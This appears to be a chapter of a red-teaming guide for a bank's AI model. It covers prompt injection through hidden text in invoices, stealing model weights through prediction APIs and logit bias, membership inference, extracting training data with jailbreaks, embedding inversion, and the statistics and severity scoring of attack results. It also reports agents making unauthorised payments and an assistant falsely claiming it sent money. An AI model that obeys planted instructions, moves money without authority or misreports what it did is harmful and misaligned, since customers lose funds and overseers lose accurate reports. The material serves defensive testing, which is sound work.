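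**Human approval.** The customer confirms risky actions in the bank's app. This takes time, and if she has to confirm everything, she will probably stop reading the requests. Instructing the model to ask for approval also isn't enough. OpenAI tested agents on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions but no injection attacks. Telling the agents when to ask for confirmation cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. The bank's payment system can enforce approval by refusing every payment that lacks a confirmation.

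A filter is a separate model that looks for hostile text. Filters are easy to add, and they block unsophisticated attacks. They also block some harmless documents, and stricter filters block more of them. The tester should run a few hundred ordinary invoices through the filter and report how many it rejects.

### What a finding has to show

Suppose the assistant follows a hidden instruction in an invoice and answers the customer in rhyme. This is a useful lead because it proves that text in an invoice can change the assistant's behaviour, although nobody has been harmed yet. A competent tester then checks whether hidden instructions can also make the assistant use the payment tool or open another customer's record.

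A certification should require candidates to take at least one lead that far. For each finding, the candidate would state who could have planted the text and in which channel, show the tool calls that followed, prove the outcome from the ledger or the leaked reference number, and report how often the attack succeeded. The candidate would also name the control that should have stopped the attack, then repeat the attack after the examiner switches that control on.

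The examiner can include two traps that candidates will get wrong if they read only the chat. In one, the assistant says it has sent £500, but the model made this up and the ledger shows no payment. In the other, the chat shows only a polite summary of an invoice, but £180 has left the account.

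## Probing a model for its parameters and private data

A tester can also attack a model just by asking it questions and using the answers to work out information its owner meant to keep private, such as the model's weights or a customer's data.

### Solving for a classifier's weights

Suppose the bank's fraud classifier turns a score s (the weighted features plus a constant) into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), as in the evasion example. Anyone who sees p can recover the score:

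s = ln(p / (1 − p))

Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A classifier with d features has d weights and a constant, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all of them. With two features, three queries would do:

| Features sent | Probability returned | Score | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.12 | −2.0 | The constant is −2.0 |
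| 1, 0 | 0.27 | −1.0 | The first weight is 1.0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.18 | −1.5 | The second weight is 0.5 |

The tester can check the result with a fourth query. The copy predicts a score of −0.5 for the features 1 and 1, which is a probability of 0.38, and the bank's API should return the same.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method on Amazon's machine-learning service, attacking models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying two models took 650 and 1,485 queries, and each attack finished within three minutes. They also copied two decision trees on another service, BigML, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies matched the originals on every input tested. At the minimum price Google then charged for such queries, $0.50 per thousand, the largest attack would have cost about $2.

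A decision tree has no equation to solve, so the attack on BigML identified each path through the tree by the confidence value at its end, which is usually unique to that path. The attacker changed one feature at a time and watched for the value to change, which showed where the tree split.

Returning only "held" or "passed" makes a model harder to copy but doesn't prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues copied several kinds of model to more than 99% agreement using only such labels, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. An outsider attacking the bank could need to make 100,000 payments to copy a classifier with 1,000 features, and can't set most of those features directly. Someone with a stolen key to the classifier's API can set the features directly and doesn't need to make any payments. A finding should therefore state how many queries the attack took and who could have sent them.

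It should also measure the copy on the payments that matter. If the classifier holds 1% of payments, a useless copy that passes every payment still agrees with it 99% of the time. A better test is to craft thefts that evade the copy and count how many also get past the original.

### The last layer of a production language model

Nobody has published a comparable way to copy a whole production language model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They describe it as the first precise information stolen from a deployed language model.

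Before a language model picks its next token, it has reduced the conversation to a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to get a *logit*, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary:

logits = W × hidden state

The vocabulary is much larger than h. The original Llama models had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of the same h columns of W. If h were 2, all the lists would lie on one plane, and a third list would add no new dimension.

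An attacker can find h by sending random prompts and counting the independent directions among the answers. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the count stops rising at 2,048, however many prompts the attacker sends. The same calculation, a singular value decomposition, also gives W with its columns mixed by an unknown h × h matrix.

Commercial APIs didn't return all the logits. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers used the bias to force four tokens at a time into the top five alongside a reference token, then subtracted the bias to get the original difference between each token's logit and the reference token's. They repeated this across the vocabulary to get the differences for every token.

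| OpenAI model | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | About $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the attacks and confirmed that the recovered sizes were correct. To protect the weights, the researchers didn't extract the final layers of the GPT-3.5 models.

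OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest, as one defence, refusing requests that both use the bias and ask for log-probabilities, because the attack costs ten times as much when it can't combine them. The attack would still be possible, since a version that used only the bias took 3.7 queries per logit. The researchers saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing the layer, and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it.

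A tester hired by the bank would need the supplier's permission to try any of this on the assistant's model, and would rarely have a good reason to. It is more useful to check whether the bank's own APIs return more than their callers need, such as a fraud probability to six decimal places when the payment system only needs a yes or no.

### Planting markers where private data sits

Private data can leak from at least five places in the bank's system. The tester can plant a *marker* (also called a *canary*) in each one. A marker is invented text containing a random string, like the reference numbers in the test customers' records.

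| Where the data sits | How it could leak | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A model recites a record or responds to it differently | Invented records added before training |
| System prompt | The assistant repeats its instructions | A random string in the test copy's prompt |
| Retrieved documents | The software fetches a page the customer may not read | A letter from an invented customer |
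| Another user's session | A shared cache or memory returns somebody else's text | A phrase typed from a second test account |
| Embeddings | A thief turns stolen embeddings back into text | Invented letters in the document store |

If the assistant gives a tester a marker that belongs to another test customer, the tester has found a real leak without exposing any actual customer's data in the chat or the report. Each place needs its own marker so that the tester can also tell where the leak came from.

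The random part has to be long enough that the assistant couldn't guess it. With 12 random digits there are a trillion possibilities, so even after 10,000 attempts the chance of a correct guess is about one in 100 million. The tester should also search for altered forms, since a model may add spaces to a number or translate the words around it. Afterwards the bank has to delete the markers, or an invented customer could appear in its accounts.

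### The prompt, the documents and other people's sessions

To test the system prompt, the tester asks the assistant to repeat, translate or summarise what came before the first message. A plausible set of rules in reply doesn't prove a leak, because a model can easily invent the instructions a bank's assistant would probably have. Getting the same rules in ten separate sessions is somewhat better evidence, though the model could be making the same guess each time. Finding the marker in the reply confirms the leak. Otherwise, the bank can compare the reply with the real prompt.

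No wording in a system prompt reliably keeps the prompt secret, so it should contain nothing that would do harm if a customer read it. Passwords and API keys belong in the software that calls the tools.

With retrieved documents, the question is whether the software checks permissions before it searches. The tester creates two customers, A and B, gives each a letter with a marker, logs in as A and asks about the subject of B's letter. The tester then reads the retrieval log as well as the reply. If the software fetched B's letter and the model happened not to quote it, the flaw is still there, and a different question may bring the text out. Telling the model not to reveal other customers' letters is a weak fix. The bank should filter the search by customer, so that B's letter never reaches the model when A is asking. (Hostile text in a document can also cause a leak, by telling the assistant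 to send what it has read somewhere else.)

Leaks between sessions usually come from ordinary software rather than the language model. For example, the bank might save money by storing answers and reusing them when a later question looks similar. If B asks "What's my balance?" and the software stores the reply without B's name attached, A could ask the same question and see B's balance. A web tester would recognise this bug.

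To look for such leaks, the tester uses several accounts at once, enters a different marker in each, and searches each account's replies for the other accounts' markers. The accounts should ask the same questions at nearly the same time, since a fault in the cache may appear only under load. If each account reached a different server, a clean result is weak evidence that customers on the same server can't see each other's data.

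### Was this record in the training data?

The fraud classifier returns only a score, so it can't output a customer's record. The score can still reveal whether the record was in the training set, which may be enough to link the customer to a fraud.

The simplest membership inference attack exploits models' tendency to do better on records they trained on. The attacker computes the model's loss on a record whose correct answer they know, and guesses "member" if the loss is low. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this on an image classifier with equal numbers of members and non-members. The attack was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest losses, the ones it rated most likely to be members. It did much better on the 1% with the highest losses, all of which were non-members.

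Average accuracy hides this difference. Suppose 10,000 customers were in the training data and another 10,000 were not, and compare two attacks:

| | Loose attack | Cautious attack |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged (true-positive rate) | 6,000 (60%) | 200 (2%) |
| Non-members flagged (false-positive rate) | 4,000 (40%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Flagged customers who are members (precision) | 60% | 95% |
| Accuracy over all 20,000 | 60% | 51% |

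The cautious attack correctly classifies 200 members and 9,990 non-members, or 10,190 of the 20,000 customers. That is about 51% accuracy, barely better than random guessing. Yet 200 of the 210 people it identifies as members really are members, while the loose attack gives no firm answer about anyone.

Precision also depends on the proportion of candidates that are members. With only 100 members and 10,000 non-members, the cautious attack would flag 2 members and 10 non-members, for a precision of 17%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, which doesn't depend on that proportion. A tester should report this rate too, along with a realistic estimate of the proportion, before telling the bank how serious the risk is.

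They also built a stronger attack, the *likelihood-ratio attack* or LiRA, which allows for the fact that some records are easy to classify whether or not the model has seen them:

1. Train many *shadow models* like the target, each on a random half of the available data, so that every record is in about half of the training sets.
2. For one record, get each shadow model's confidence p in the correct answer and convert it to ln(p / (1 − p)), which follows a roughly normal curve.
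3. Fit one normal curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that didn't.
4. Get the target's confidence in the same record, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

Suppose the shadow models that didn't train on a record average 1.0 on the converted scale (73% confidence), those that did average 3.0 (95%), and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model scores 3.0 on the record, the ratio is e², or about 7.4, in favour of membership. For an easy record, the two curves nearly coincide and the ratio stays close to 1, so the attack provides little evidence either way.

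With 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members for CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs also used to test evasion, and 27.6% for CIFAR-100. The simple loss attack found 0.0% for both. Another earlier attack was less accurate than the loss attack on CIFAR-10 (53.5% compared with 59.4%) but found 2.2% of the members.

This test is practical for the bank. Each CIFAR-10 model took six minutes to train, so training 256 in sequence would take about 26 hours, and a fraud classifier may well train faster. The tester needs the training records, similar records that the classifier hasn't seen, and the training code. If there is no time to train shadow models, the tester can calculate the ratio of the classifier's average loss on new records to its average loss on training records. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*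 (2026) reports a strong relationship between this ratio and LiRA's success.

### Membership inference on language models

LiRA takes far more compute on a language model, since each shadow model must also be a language model. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 such models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to find out whether earlier attacks that used less compute had failed because they were weak or because the task is hard.

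The main reported measure is the AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. When the models trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs, LiRA beat guessing but stayed below 0.7 at every model size. Its AUC was 0.699 on a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 on the largest. Repetition made the attack stronger. Its AUC rose from 0.620 on a model trained once on its data to 0.744 on a model of the same design trained twice on half the data.

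An AUC is an average, so by itself it doesn't rule out a few confident identifications. But of the 1,000 texts that LiRA flagged most strongly in one model, 287 weren't in that model's training data. Even an attacker with unusually good resources would have been wrong on more than a quarter of the strongest cases.

Some earlier papers reported AUCs near 0.8 for attacks that needed much less compute. Many of those papers treated texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. Old and new texts differ in other ways, such as the events they mention, so an attack could score well just by distinguishing old texts from new ones.

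For the bank, this makes membership inference a low priority for a rented model trained on web text. It is more worrying if the bank has fine-tuned a model on a few thousand customers' letters, training on each letter several times. The results on repetition suggest this, but Hayes and colleagues didn't test fine-tuned models.

### Getting a language model to recite its training data

*Extraction* recovers the training text itself. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the usual test is to take 100 tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50 and check whether it generates the other 50.

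In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from open models. ChatGPT's training as an assistant mostly kept it from revealing what it had memorised, but they found an attack that made it emit training data 150 times as often as normal.

Memorisation varies a great deal between models and texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models hadn't memorised most books. But Llama 3.1 70B could produce almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given its first few words.

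Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, then tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They extracted 95.8% of the same book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They needed a jailbreak for Claude and GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures aren't a ranking. Most of the experiments on the eleven in-copyright books recovered 10% or less, and all four models are now old. The study is still good evidence that safeguards in a commercial product may not prevent extraction.

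A famous novel is a poor stand-in for a customer's letter, though, because the web is full of copies and quotations of *Harry Potter*, while a letter to the bank probably exists only once. The assistant's supplier also shouldn't have the bank's letters in its training data unless the bank's contract lets the supplier train on customers' conversations.

### When a match counts as memorisation

A model can reproduce text it hasn't memorised, because much text is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving the model OLMo 2 32B two sets of 5,000 Wikipedia passages, one from its training data and the other from articles dated after its training ended.

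| Length of the continuation | Exact matches, training passages | False-positive rate, from later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Nearly a quarter of the apparent extractions at 10 tokens could therefore be luck. At 50 tokens, hardly any could.

Researchers still disagree about how much copyrighted text fine-tuned models can reproduce. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) claims that fine-tuned commercial models can reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper's reply, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), points out that this figure counts matches as short as five words, when the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, which could have given away some of the wording. Cooper accepts that the study's longest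 matches, at hundreds of words, are real extraction. The criticism of the 85–90% figure seems sound, although Cooper co-wrote much of the research behind the 50-token standard.

A tester at the bank can't use the 50-token minimum, because a name and an account number take up far fewer tokens. The minimum exists because ordinary English is predictable. Random numbers are not, so the tester can use short markers, as long as they also test markers the model has never seen for comparison.

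Suppose the bank is about to fine-tune a model on customers' letters. The tester writes 199 invented letters, each with a random reference number, chooses 100 at random to add to the training data and holds back the other 99. After training, the tester gives the model the start of each letter and records the probability it assigns to the correct number. For each planted letter,

p-value = (1 + number of held-back letters that score at least as high) / (99 + 1)

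A planted letter that beats all 99 gets 1/100. If the model had memorised nothing, about one of the 100 planted letters would still do this by luck, so a single success is little evidence of memorisation, but thirty successes would be strong evidence.

Memorised text may be impractical to extract. Using this kind of comparison, Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts could expect to extract only 12.3% word for word. The tester should report whether the model has memorised the markers and how many attempts it takes to extract one.

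Markers have to be added before training, a drawback that Carlini and colleagues note membership inference doesn't have. If the bank has already trained its model, the tester has to use real letters from the training data and an equal number of similar letters that weren't in it, under stricter rules on who may see the output.

### Turning embeddings back into text

The bank's document store keeps an embedding, a list of numbers, for each passage. Morris and colleagues (2023) showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that embeddings can be used to reconstruct text, though developers sometimes assume they are safe to share. Their method, vec2text, guesses the text, then repeatedly computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the stolen one and revises the guess.

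Vec2text takes many queries to prepare because the attacker has to train a separate inversion model for each embedding model, using 5 million passages and their embeddings, according to *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025). The method in that paper works on any embedding model without this training, and it recovered sensitive information from more than 80% of a set of emails from the energy company Enron. *ALGEN* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the data needed to a small number of leaked samples.

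Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried the vec2text attack on two commercial embedding models and an older open one. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small leaked the most. The attack recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones from it exactly, ignoring capitals and spaces. These texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, so the rates for whole letters could be different. Counting only exact matches can also understate the leak, because a thief who gets a sentence slightly wrong may still learn the customer's name and debt.

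Every inversion attack compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) needs either access to the embedding model or some leaked texts with their embeddings. The bank downloaded its embedding model from a public repository, so anyone who identifies the model can query their own copy without limit.

The tester puts invented letters in the test store, with made-up names, amounts and reference numbers as markers. The tester then copies only the letters' embeddings, runs an inversion attack on them and counts how many markers it recovers. The markers should include names and amounts because long random numbers may be harder to recover than ordinary words. The tester also checks who can read the embeddings, including any outside company that hosts the store. If an attack works, the bank should restrict access to the embeddings as tightly as access to the letters. Adding random noise to the embeddings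 makes vec2text less effective, but presumably makes the search less accurate too.

### Telling a leak from an invented answer

A language model can generate a fake customer record that looks much like a real one. Suppose the assistant's reply to a tester lists Sarah Jones as having £2,310 in an account ending in 4471. If the bank has a million customers, about 100 of them have accounts with that ending, and some may well be called Sarah Jones. Only the bank can check whether a single account matches the name, the number and the balance, and it should do this without sending the tester the real record.

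The tester must also check that their own input didn't contain the answer. A tester who asks "Is Mr Patel's balance £2,310?" and gets "Yes" has learned nothing, and neither has one who uploaded a file containing the number. Cooper and colleagues give the extreme case of a model asked to repeat a passage, which it does equally well whether or not the passage was in its training data.

An examiner could test this skill by giving candidates a log with three account numbers in the assistant's replies. The model invented one number, copied another from the customer's own message and took the third from a different customer's letter. Candidates would have to identify which number was leaked and cite the evidence that rules out the other two.

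### What a black-box tester can't establish

A tester with only a chat window can prove that a leak exists, but not that there is none. Cooper and colleagues stress that failing to extract a text isn't evidence that the model hasn't memorised it, since another prompt might succeed. A commercial API may also not provide the probabilities needed for the stronger tests, as Ahmed and colleagues found.

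The tester may not even know which part of the system leaked. A customer's address in a reply could have come from the training data, a retrieved letter, a cache or stored notes, and each would need a different repair. So the tester should ask for the following access when the two sides agree the scope:

| What the tester wants to establish | Access to request |
|---|---|
| Whether the fraud classifier reveals who was in its training data | Training records, similar unseen records and the training code |
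| Whether a fine-tuned model has memorised letters | Token probabilities, and the chance to plant markers before training |
| Which part of the assistant leaked | The system prompt, and logs of retrieval, tool calls and the cache |
| Whether customers can see each other's data | Several test accounts on the same server |
| Whether a thief could invert the embeddings | A copy of the test store and the name of the embedding model |
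| Whether the supplier keeps or trains on conversations | The contract and a written statement from the supplier |

No test can settle the last of these, because the supplier's storage is outside the bank's control. If the bank refuses the rest, the tester can still run the attacks through the chat window, but should report that "no marker appeared in 5,000 attempts", not that "the assistant doesn't leak customer data".

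## Measuring and reporting results that vary from run to run

Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the bank's assistant may pay a thief £180 when the tester uploads a hostile invoice, then ignore the same invoice on the next upload. The payment is worth reporting because it proves that the attack can work, but it doesn't show whether the attack works nine times in ten or once in a thousand. A single failure is even weaker evidence, because the same attack may succeed on the next upload.

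Either result can also go out of date when the supplier changes the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) excludes commercial models partly because suppliers often update or withdraw them without notice.

### What an attack success rate measures

The *attack success rate* is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. If the invoice triggers a payment in 6 of 40 uploads, the rate is 15%. That number applies only to the conditions of the test, so the tester has to keep them fixed and write them down:

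| What to record | Entry for the invoice |
|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's exact version name, with the dates of the first and last runs |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit and any reasoning mode |
| System prompt and tools | Copies of the prompt, the tool descriptions and any filters |
| Attack | The invoice file and the customer's message |
| Attempts | 40, each in a new session with the test account reset |
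| Success criterion | The ledger shows money leaving for the account named in the hidden text |

*Temperature* controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely token. At higher values, it picks unlikely tokens more often.

Published rates often differ in what they count as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that compared two ways of jailbreaking the same model. One method got a single response to each harmful request and scored 31%. The other got 392 responses to each, picked the most promising one and scored 89%. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean the second method is a much better attack, because a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

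Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to one of the safest models from another study. They tried each request 50 times at a high temperature, and the model complied at least once with 83% of them. Most of the jailbreaks in the other study had scored below 60% on the same model, also with about 50 tries. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different graders. A tester should therefore report both the success rate per attempt and the chance of at least one success in as many attempts as an attacker could realistically make.

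### How many tries are enough

If the true success rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the tester sees no success in 100 tries. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which 100 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The attack could therefore still work about 3% of the time. With more than about 30 tries, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries. The tester planned 40 tries per attack for the assistant. If all 40 fail, the attack could still work up to 7% of the time. A smaller budget would allow only four tries, and if all four fail, the attack could still work up to 53% of the time, which makes the result nearly useless.

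Now suppose an attack works 2% of the time and a thief tries it 50 times. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

A rate that sounds negligible gives the thief better than even odds.

Finally, suppose the tester wants a 95% chance of seeing that 2% flaw at least once. The number of tries has to satisfy 0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3, so 149 tries

The report should also give a confidence interval for any rate above zero. Six successes in 40 attempts is a rate of 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 30%.

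### When tries aren't independent

These formulas assume that every try has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. A tester can easily break that assumption by accident. An earlier refusal may influence the next try if both are in the same session. If the software stores and reuses answers, or the temperature is zero, 100 tries may provide little more information than one. If the supplier updates the model halfway through, the measured success rate is an average across two models.

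Averaging success rates across different attacks is also misleading. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of five malicious tasks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. Hidden instructions succeeded 57% of the time on average with one try at each task, and 80% with 25 tries. If every task had had a 57% chance on every try, 25 tries would have made success practically certain on all five. The average reached only 80% because some tasks succeeded much more often than others and repeating an attack doesn't help if it almost never works, so the formulas are reliable only for one attack at a time.

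The assumption fails most badly when the attacker learns. A thief who sees one invoice fail can reword it, so the fiftieth try may be far more likely to work than the first. The 3% bound covers only the exact invoice that the tester repeated 100 times. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, developing them on some of the agent's ordinary tasks and measuring them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one, and repeating the old attack wouldn't have revealed that difference.

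Measuring an attack on fresh runs also keeps luck from inflating its reported success rate. Suppose a tester tries 60 attacks 40 times each, and every one has a true success rate of 5%. There is still a 57% chance that at least one of them succeeds six or more times, for an apparent rate of 15% or higher. A tester who reports the best attack from these runs will probably overstate its success rate. With little extra work, the tester can correct this by running that attack another 40 times and reporting only the new result.

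### Who decides that an attack worked

Software can check the invoice outcome by applying a rule to the ledger. Rules are quick and consistent, but they catch only what their author thought of. For example, a search for a leaked account number will miss one that the assistant has spelled out in words. Other outcomes, such as whether a reply contains useful advice on laundering money, need judgement. People can judge these, but they are slow and sometimes disagree, so testers often use another language model to grade the replies.

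A grader can miss real successes, which lowers its true-positive rate (TPR), or count failures as successes, which raises its false-positive rate (FPR). On average,

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%. The grader is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other. This would happen if the grader recognised 76% of successes and wrongly counted 16% of failures as successes on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. A client comparing two suppliers could choose one over the other because of the grader's mistakes.

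False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If 2% of replies are real successes, and the grader flags 90% of those and 5% of the failures, the measured success rate is 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the apparent successes are errors. The error is larger if the tester counts an attack as successful when the grader flags any one of 50 replies. An attack that never works would then be counted as successful 92% of the time.

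Schwinn and colleagues found this kind of error in practice. They ran five attack methods on four openly available models, collected 6,642 human labels of the replies, and compared those labels with the verdicts of four commonly used graders. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the graders did only slightly better than chance. For one grader and one model, the AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance. One attack method sends many slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the reply that a grader rates most harmful. In one comparison, it seemed to be the most successful attack, but it came last after the researchers corrected for false positives. Taking a vote among graders didn't solve the problem, because they were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong.

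The sample was unusually hard, though. People labelled only replies that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. Graders would presumably do better on an ordinary mix of replies. The labellers also counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even when the instructions it gave wouldn't have worked, so a grader with a stricter definition would give some different labels without being wrong. The study is good evidence that graders need to be checked before they are trusted, but it doesn't show that every grader is useless.

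To check one, the tester can have people label a random sample of the replies it flagged and another of those it didn't, then estimate both error rates for that system and that attack. Rearranging the formula gives a corrected rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example above, that is (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 2%. When the measured rate is this close to the FPR, a small error in the estimated FPR changes the answer a lot. It is then better for people to read every flagged reply.

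### Rating one invoice for severity

The bank also needs to know what to fix first. Suppose the hidden text makes the assistant pay £180 to the thief and put the customer's account details in the payment reference, where the thief can read them. The attack works in 15% of uploads, and the bank doesn't ask the customer to confirm the payment.

CVSS, the usual scoring system for software vulnerabilities, runs from 0 to 10 and has no place to enter the 15%. For this finding, a tester could reasonably say that the thief attacks over the internet and needs no account at the bank, but that the attack is complex and the victim has to upload the invoice. The harm to confidentiality and integrity is high, and there is none to availability or to other systems. An OWASP worked example with exactly these ratings scores 7.4, or High. That example concerns a deepfake used to extort money from a chief executive,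 so two very different problems get the same score. A tester who treated the payment system as a separate system would also have to rate the harm to it, which could change the score.

OWASP's own system for AI agents, AIVSS, starts from the CVSS score and adds to it. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft to March. The tester gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors, then calculates:

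uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The bank's assistant might get 1 for autonomy, for taking instructions in ordinary language and for unpredictability. It might get 0.5 for its tools, its use of context, its partial logs and its memory within a session. It would get 0 for the other three factors, which are changing identity, working with other agents and modifying itself. The sum is 5. The threat multiplier is 0.97, because a working attack exists but nobody has reported criminals using it, and the mitigation factor is 1, because no effective mitigation is in place. The uplift is 2.6 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.26, and the final score is 8.7, still High.

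AIVSS is most informative when the CVSS score is low. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers, and a CVSS score of 2.1 becomes an AIVSS score of 7.1. For such cases, OWASP advises restricting what the agent can do instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. But all ten worked examples are rated High or Critical, seven of them Critical, partly because they assume no mitigation. If real findings cluster the same way, the scores won't help a bank decide where to start. OWASP warns against averaging scores or ranking findings within a band by their decimals. AIVSS also leaves out the success rate, although it accounts for unpredictability.

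An estimate of business impact can include the attack's success rate. If the bank guesses that thieves could get customers to upload 2,000 such invoices a month, the expected loss is 2,000 × 15% × £180, or £54,000 a month. The interval of 6% to 30% gives a range of roughly £22,000 to £108,000, excluding the cost of investigations and lost customers. The 2,000 is the least certain figure, and public records won't help much to refine it. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that prompt injection kept first place in OWASP's ranking despite few recorded incidents. OWASP says there are few because companies work so hard to block prompt injection that few successful attacks become public.

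The harm an attack could do can matter more than its success rate. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom, so even a low success rate on the ransom task would deserve attention. The bank may also decide that any flaw that lets a stranger move customers' money is urgent, whatever the expected loss. For this finding, the report should lead with the payment, the success rate and the estimated loss. It can also include a CVSS score for the bank to enter in its tracking software.

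Other scales in development rate jailbreaks and suit this finding less well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted one that rates a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The invoice would presumably get a zero for capability gain because it gives the thief no new hacking ability, even though it would cost the bank money. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft until then. Anthropic has also published an early draft of its own scale.

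### Evidence, repairs and retests

The bank's developers should be able to repeat the attack without the tester. They need the invoice, the recorded conditions, the ledger entries and the logs of all 40 attempts, including the 34 failures. A script that resets the test account and runs the attack again is better than screenshots. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, prioritizes attacks written as code that others can check and regenerate. Detailed logs matter because nobody can reconstruct them later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the data other researchers had logged wasn't enough to settle their questions.

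To reproduce the finding, the developers need to see a similar rate of payments, not a payment every time. At a true rate of 15%, they have a 20% chance of seeing no payment if they upload the invoice ten times. The report should tell them to upload it at least 19 times, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one payment.

As with other weaknesses in models, the recommendation will usually be a mitigation rather than a patch. OWASP's project leads, quoted by Help Net Security, want developers to build systems so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". In the invoice example, the bank could have its payment system require confirmation of every new payee. It could also add a filter to lower the attack's success rate.

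To retest the confirmation rule, the tester sends the payment system a request without a confirmation and checks that the system refuses it. A handful of tries is enough because ordinary software gives the same answer each time. Retesting the filter takes more tries. Suppose the invoice succeeded 6 times in 40 before the change and 3 times in 40 afterwards. The rate seems to have halved, but a gap at least that large would appear nearly half the time even if the filter had done nothing. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is now below 2%, the tester needs 149 tries without a success, or 299 to claim that it is below 1%.

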